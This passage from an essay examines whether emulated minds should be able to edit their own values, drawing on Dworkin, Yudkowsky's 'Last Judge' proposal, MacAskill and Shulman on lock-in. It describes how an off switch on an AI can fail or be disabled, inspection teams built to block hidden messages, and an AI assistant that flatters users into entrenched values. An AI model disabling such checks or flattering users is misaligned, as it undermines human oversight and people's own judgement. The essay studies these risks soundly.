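Dementia is closer to her case. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to a medical student to be one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo, while she was well, had signed an instruction refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He thinks doctors should obey it. People want pleasant experiences, but they also want their lives as a whole to be good by their own standards. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so he thinks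 her earlier view still counts.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). Obeying the instruction could mean letting a contented woman die because of beliefs she no longer holds. People also sign such instructions without knowing what the illness will be like for them, and not everyone cares as much as Dworkin supposes about the overall shape of a life. Even people who give instructions may not want others to follow them strictly. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues asked 150 patients about treatment if they developed advanced Alzheimer's. They found that 39 per cent would allow no departure from their instructions, while 31 per cent would give their doctor and family complete freedom to override them.

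Dworkin's argument would support the unedited caseworker's veto only if the edits had damaged the later caseworker's ability to judge her own life. The argument depends on Margo having lost that ability, and the edited caseworker may have kept it. If she can still think about what she wants her life to be, Dworkin's respect for people's own judgement would favour her latest decision.

Dresser's worry about ignorance is less serious for an emulation, since the first caseworker can talk to a copy that has lived with the edit. Her other worry depends on when the judge intervenes. If the judge refuses an edit in advance, the caseworker stays as she is and loses only an opportunity. An earlier self needs a much stronger claim to order a reset after the caseworker has lived with the edit for twenty years, because the reset ends the life of someone who may be perfectly happy, as Margo was.

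### The copies who do the judging

Each request in the scheme involves a test copy who lives for a year and a judge who lives for at least an afternoon. If the keyholders delete the test copy after each verdict, they will have ended a thousand lives, each a year long, after the first thousand requests.

Bradley and Saad treat this kind of deletion as a serious wrong when a company does it to Emma. They accept that a person might survive having her memory erased, but not being deleted with nothing left behind. By that standard, resetting the judge seems less harmful, because she loses an afternoon and the same person wakes next time. Shulman notes that some people would regard replacing an emulation with a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Philosophers are divided about a similar case, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy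 elsewhere. In a 2009 survey Shulman cites, more than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die.

The people who discussed Gandhi-Einstein also disagreed about the resets. One called them mass murder and would consider them only because everyone else's lives were at stake. Another would have volunteered after some shorter trial runs to get used to the idea.

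Unlike Emma, the caseworker could agree to the scheme before anybody ran it. But a test copy may feel differently after a year of making friends, and the first caseworker can't be sure that she would have accepted deletion. An emulation could remove this conflict by editing out its fear of deletion, so that every later copy consented cheerfully. Bradley and Saad argue that consent produced by deception or brainwashing doesn't excuse mistreatment. By the same reasoning, the keyholders should seek consent from the version that existed before the edit. A good life for the surviving caseworker doesn't make up for deleting the copies either, because they are different people and receive none of it.

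The keyholders could pause test copies instead of deleting them, and run them again when there was room. Or they could let each one continue as a separate person. The caseworker would then have to support a new person every time she wanted an edit, though this would discourage frivolous requests.

### A judge who can only stop things

Yudkowsky asked "should the past have a veto over the future?" when considering how to check an AI built to carry out humanity's idealised wishes. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to the America of 1800. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery was gone, but most would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to them. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us, because people's morals will keep improving.

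Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would see the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could approve or reject it but not ask for changes. He would let the programmers stop the AI but not steer it. If they rejected an outcome, they could try again with a different design, but only about three times in all, because picking among many outcomes would amount to choosing the future themselves. A choice among three options gives someone about 1.6 bits of influence, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

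By that measure, a veto over every edit gives the first version a lot of control over later ones. If the caseworker proposes a thousand edits and her first version rules on each, the first version gets up to a thousand bits of influence, and the later caseworker is largely someone the first version has selected. That might be acceptable to a person who wants to stay much as she is, but it would heavily restrict anyone who hoped to outgrow herself.

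A single verdict after a century would leave the later versions much freer, but a refusal would undo a hundred years of someone's life, and the keyholders might be unwilling to carry it out. One verdict every ten years is a possible compromise. The original would still judge each time, and no refusal would undo more than a decade.

The keyholders also have to obey her. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an online critique, describes several ways that a judge with an off switch could fail. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it because they are certain their plan is right. Sensible people might also disable it after repeated refusals, because they believed the judge was malfunctioning and feared that a rival would act first. The caseworker's employer could easily reason like that after the twentieth refusal, and might even be right if the judge is fifty years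 out of date.

The critique also describes a judge that is a mind a computer has derived from a man called Steve, using a mistaken theory of what he is. The judge knows that it isn't really Steve, and it feels so uneasy about overruling actual human beings that it approves a plan Steve would have hated if he had understood it. A woken snapshot might feel a similar unease about overruling a later version of herself who has fifty more years of experience and a life to lose. Having been awake for only an afternoon, she may decide that it isn't her place to refuse.

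Finally, the critique compares the off switch to a seatbelt, which endangers a driver who believes it will protect him in any crash. If the caseworker trusted her first version to catch every mistake, she might try edits she would otherwise have avoided.

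## Can an emulation's values be fixed for good, and should they be?

The caseworker's first version is a stored snapshot that people run only to judge edits, so she will want the same things in a thousand years as she does today. A working emulation has to learn, so it can't stay the same as easily. Even if someone found a way to lock in its values, competitors who accepted riskier edits might put it out of business, and any mistakes in those values would become permanent.

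### Storing a mind and running one

Computers keep data intact by storing several copies and comparing them. Suppose a stored mind takes up a petabyte, or 8 quadrillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. Once a year, a machine compares the copies and sets every bit to the value most copies hold. An error then survives only if more than half the copies flip the same bit in the same year.

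| Number of copies | Errors to expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion a year |
| 3 | 24,000 a year |
| 5 | one every 12 years or so |
| 7 | about 280 in a billion years |
| 9 | a 0.1 per cent chance of even one in a billion years |

The failure rate is invented. The copies would also have to be kept in different places so that they fail independently, and somebody would have to replace worn-out hardware. But a few extra copies make such a large difference that storing a mind accurately looks like the easy part.

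In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by digital minds could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate interference would end it. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises how this would work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). A government would give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and store copies of the AGI in several places. The working copies would change as they learned, so the government would reload the original from time to time to check that the working copies still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

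The government has to consult the original because error correction doesn't work on a mind that is learning. If a machine removed every difference between the caseworker and her backup, she would forget each letter as soon as she had read it, but if it ignored the differences, it would miss any change in her values. It would have to separate changes in memory from changes in values, and if tsvibt is right that a value is spread across the whole mind, there may be no clean division. Shulman's regularly reset workers avoid the problem only because they never build up experience.

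Experience can change values quickly, too. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot. Their values in the area of morality they discussed moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the change lasted. A ban on self-editing would not prevent this kind of change in an emulation, and one running at a thousand times human speed could have many conversations in a week.

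An emulation could try to prevent value drift by relying on an adviser that remembered its old values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models people who use an AI assistant that has learned their past preferences and sticks to them. Because the assistant fits them well, they trust it and use it more, and its advice then holds them to those preferences, which the paper calls the trust trap. If the assistant also flatters them, they may not notice that its advice no longer matches what they want, so they won't know when to overrule it. This result comes from a model, not from observing real users, but it suggests that an emulation could become stuck with its old values without editing itself or deciding to keep them.

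### How small errors add up

Suppose each of the caseworker's edits randomly raises or lowers how much she cares about the applicants by 1 per cent of its original strength. Because these changes partly cancel out, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching about 32 per cent after 1,000 edits. Now suppose each edit also takes away a steady 0.1 per cent. These losses are a tenth the size of the random changes, but they never cancel, so after 1,000 edits they add up to 100 per cent.

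| Edits | Typical random change | Steady loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 20% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 100% |

(If each edit took 0.1 per cent of whatever was left, instead of 0.1 per cent of the original amount, she would lose about 63 per cent.)

Someone who checked each edit separately would not notice the loss. Every edit would move her up by 0.9 per cent or down by 1.1 per cent, so an alarm set at 2 per cent would never go off. Comparing her with her first version is better, but for the first hundred edits the loss is no larger than the change that chance alone would typically produce. The loss is twice as large as that change only after about 400 edits, and by then she has lost 40 per cent.

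Copies could reveal the steady loss much sooner. Suppose sixteen copies each made their own series of similar edits, with independent random errors. Averaging the copies would shrink the random part to a quarter, so the steady loss would stand out just as clearly after 25 edits, when each copy had lost only 2.5 per cent. This wouldn't work if the copies made identical edits in identical circumstances, because their random errors would be the same.

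Edits might all push an emulation's values in the same direction if they are chosen to improve what is easy to measure. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a forum post, lists every reason its author could think of why human intelligence amplification (HIA), such as choosing or changing the genes of future children, might increase the danger from AI, including some the author doesn't believe. One is that people can most easily improve what they can measure, and IQ is easier to measure than wisdom. The post compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The caseworker's employer can count the appeals she reads but can't measure how much she cares, so edits chosen by that count could steadily weaken her concern.

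### Why one careful emulation isn't enough

If the caseworker notices the steady loss and stops editing herself, her competitors may keep editing themselves. Shulman expects employers to keep copying skilled emulations until wages fall to the cost of the hardware that runs them. A slightly more productive line of emulations could then outbid the others for computers, and the careful ones could no longer afford to run. He draws on Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which warns that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

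For example, suppose one emulation in a thousand accepts an edit that dulls its sympathy and makes it more productive, and that the ratio of edited to unedited emulations rises by 10 per cent each time the economy doubles in size. After about 73 doublings, most emulations would have dulled sympathy, even though the other 999 never edited themselves. Shulman thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks. At three weeks per doubling, this would take a little over four years.

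Restraint can even help people who don't practise it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which some people are selfish and others will cooperate if their partners do. Some use a "moral AI" that blocks them from taking certain actions, so other people can trust them. This makes cooperation possible, but the selfish people benefit more from it, so the cooperative people gradually become rarer until nobody uses the moral AI. The result holds even if people observe each other imperfectly or the AI sometimes fails to stop them, as long as these flaws are small.

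If people can refuse to deal with each other, cooperation can last without giving selfish people an advantage, although selfish people still win in some of the model's outcomes. Careful emulations might therefore do better to trade only with those who show them a full record of their edits than to bind themselves and trade with everyone. But there would have to be enough careful emulations to make a living by trading with each other.

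### Laws, treaties and a single authority

A government could ban risky edits, but Shulman doubts that a ban in one country would last. Suppose the ban slows that country's economy to doubling every four weeks, while a rival's doubles every three. If the two economies start out equal, the rival's will be about twenty times larger after a year. The first country could drop its ban or accept that the rival will dominate it. Shulman adds that a country of emulations willing to die for their shared aims might start a war that it expected to kill 90 per cent of them, since it could soon replace the dead with new copies.

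Countries could agree to a ban, but each would want proof that the others were obeying it. Shulman's joint inspection teams would run inside a program whose code anyone could read. All the members could see what the team saw, and any of them could raise an alarm. They would keep their messages short and public so that nobody could hide a secret message in them. Such a team could test every citizen for forbidden edits, which would be effective but extremely intrusive.

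If enough countries joined, they would form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to control competition everywhere. Shulman thinks emulations would try to form one, and would need to do so before they spread too widely through space. But competition might already have changed their values by then, in which case the authority would protect the wrong ones. This is why he stresses choosing the first emulations carefully.

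*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that regulators would struggle even with enhanced humans. A government might rush to build AGI if it feared being overtaken by a rival that enhanced its citizens and didn't share the method, and regulators would find very intelligent people harder to understand and to catch lying. The post also suggests that people's values may improve more slowly than their abilities, because changing one's mind about what matters depends more on time and conversation than on clever ideas. Fast emulations would have the time, but they might have to spend it on paid work.

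### What permanence would keep

An authority strong enough to stop values from drifting could also keep bad values in place. Lock-in is a state in which one set of values stays in force indefinitely and nobody can correct it. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, uses the word more broadly for any feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill objects that "lock-in" suggests nobody could change the situation, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change it but never want to.

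MacAskill gives the example of Stalin, who could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself if he had been able to upload himself in the 1950s. Self-editing would similarly allow people to fix the values in their own minds. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could shake it, and a party loyalist might prove her devotion by making it irrevocable. Others might do this under social pressure, for example to show that they would never hold a view their neighbours find disgusting.

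A person could also lock in a value without meaning to, if part of holding the value is wanting to keep it. MacAskill gives the example of someone who wants to obey a particular teacher and also wants to go on wanting this. The caseworker's edits aren't like this. She is content after the third, but she hasn't edited herself to resist a change back.

Rulers could control other people's values too. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a community of emulations in a virtual world, where whoever controls the software could program it to return the world and everybody in it to an earlier state whenever a different leader or religion began to gain power. An outsider could still attack the computer, but it might be light-years from anyone who cared. The rulers could keep scientific discoveries through each reset, so the country wouldn't have to fall behind. Shulman's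 proposed resets depend on the workers' consent, but these citizens might never know they had rebelled.

Karnofsky also points out that the same software could prevent any dictator from taking power or permanently protect basic rights. He thinks such a world could be very good or very bad, depending on how people set it up. A permanent right to leave seems much safer than a permanent religion, because people with that right can still change their minds about everything else.

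Even well-meaning people might regret fixing their values, because they would lose any later moral progress. A slaveholder who later became an abolitionist, for example, would have kept his slaves if he had made his values permanent at twenty-five. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances the same way, a society of immortal emulations would lose one source of progress, and it would lose another if it designed all its new minds to share its opinions.

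Permanence can come in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to make another twenty very likely, and then uses the twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He explains that decent people might do this because fascists could take over if the future were left open. Like Gandhi, the leaders take steps that each look reasonable at the time, but theirs lead towards permanence instead of drift.

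### Does progress need something fixed?

Someone who wants to fix at least a few values could reply that a mind can only improve by some fixed standard. If the standard changes along with the mind, the mind will approve of wherever it ends up, as Gandhi does at zero. Koene (2011), an advocate of brain emulation, gives a related reason in *Embracing competitive developments*. He expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward systems to get more reward, and he argues that a mind without a fixed purpose based on its built-in drives can end up in nihilism.

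Koene's argument supports having a fixed purpose, but not any particular one. He thinks the strongest requirement for a mind in a competitive world is a consistent reward system aimed at survival. Competition would favour that purpose anyway, and an emulation could keep it perfectly while losing all concern for anyone else.

The argument about standards is stronger, but it shows only that a mind needs some standard whenever it judges a change, not that the standard must be permanent. The slaveholder might at first have used his belief in fairness to question slavery, and years later used what he had learned from escaped slaves to question his idea of fairness. Each belief would have stayed fixed while he examined the other. But the same process could also take a mind far from where it started, as Armstrong's seven versions of himself illustrate, so a mind that changes its standards this way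 loses the guarantee that a permanent standard would offer.

An emulation could instead fix how it changes its mind, for example by permanently committing to hear opponents, keep honest records and never edit itself to ignore evidence. The slaveholder could have made these commitments at twenty-five and still become an abolitionist. The recruit could have made them and still become violent, but he would have had to keep listening to people outside the movement, which would at least have made that harder. These commitments wouldn't protect kindness directly, since an emulation could become indifferent to other people and still keep honest records.

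### Between fixed and free

One compromise is to fix a few central values and let everything else change. A country with an amendable constitution does something similar. MacAskill suggests that the American founders made some of their liberal values last for more than 250 years, in a modified but recognisable form.

However, how a mind acts on its central values depends on the parts that are free to change. Suppose the caseworker has a permanent commitment to help anyone she recognises as being in serious trouble. At first she recognises 90 out of every 100 such applicants, but after years of learning to read faster, she recognises only 30. Her commitment hasn't changed, but she no longer helps two-thirds of the people she would once have helped. To prevent this, she would also have to fix in place her ability to notice trouble, and then whatever that ability depends on, until she could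 learn very little.

Another compromise allows any value to change, but only slowly and reversibly. Suppose a value on a scale from 0 to 100 can move by at most one point a year. As with a waiting period, someone has to decide whose clock measures the year. By the caseworker's own clock, she could still move a value across the whole scale in about five weeks of outside time. By her human friends' clock, she would have to live through a thousand years of her own time to change a value by one point, so her values would seem almost permanent to her.

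A separate rule could protect reversibility by forbidding any edit that makes a later edit harder to undo. It would stop the zealot from making his faith unshakeable but would still let him convert. It wouldn't make anyone want to change back, though, and it would have to be permanent itself. If an emulation could repeal the rule, it could then make its new values irrevocable.

The third compromise is to have many different minds check one another. Karnofsky suggests that a person could send copies of herself to study a question for years, or to hear the same argument from people of different races or sexes, and learn from the copies' disagreements. Copies of different people would be better still, since they wouldn't all start with the same blind spots.

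But minds that check each other also influence each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that a group can become permanently certain of something false if its members hear their own opinions repeated back and mistake them for new evidence. This happens when they trust each other enough that the apparent evidence grows each time it goes round the group. When about a hundred people all consult one AI, it happens if each side discounts the other's opinions by a factor of less than ten. If the same condition applies to copies who all consult each other, eleven copies would need to discount each other's opinions by a factor of at least ten to avoid this, and 101 copies by a factor of at least a hundred. New evidence from outside might break the loop, but how much it would help is an open question.

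Copies could reduce the danger by writing down their judgments before hearing anyone else's. Competition would still tend to make them alike, since employers would copy whichever line was most productive. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises a similar worry about enhanced people, who might form a close community, make the same mistakes and criticise each other less. The less productive lines would keep running only if somebody kept paying for computers to run them. The most productive emulations could best afford this but would have the least to gain from keeping their critics running.
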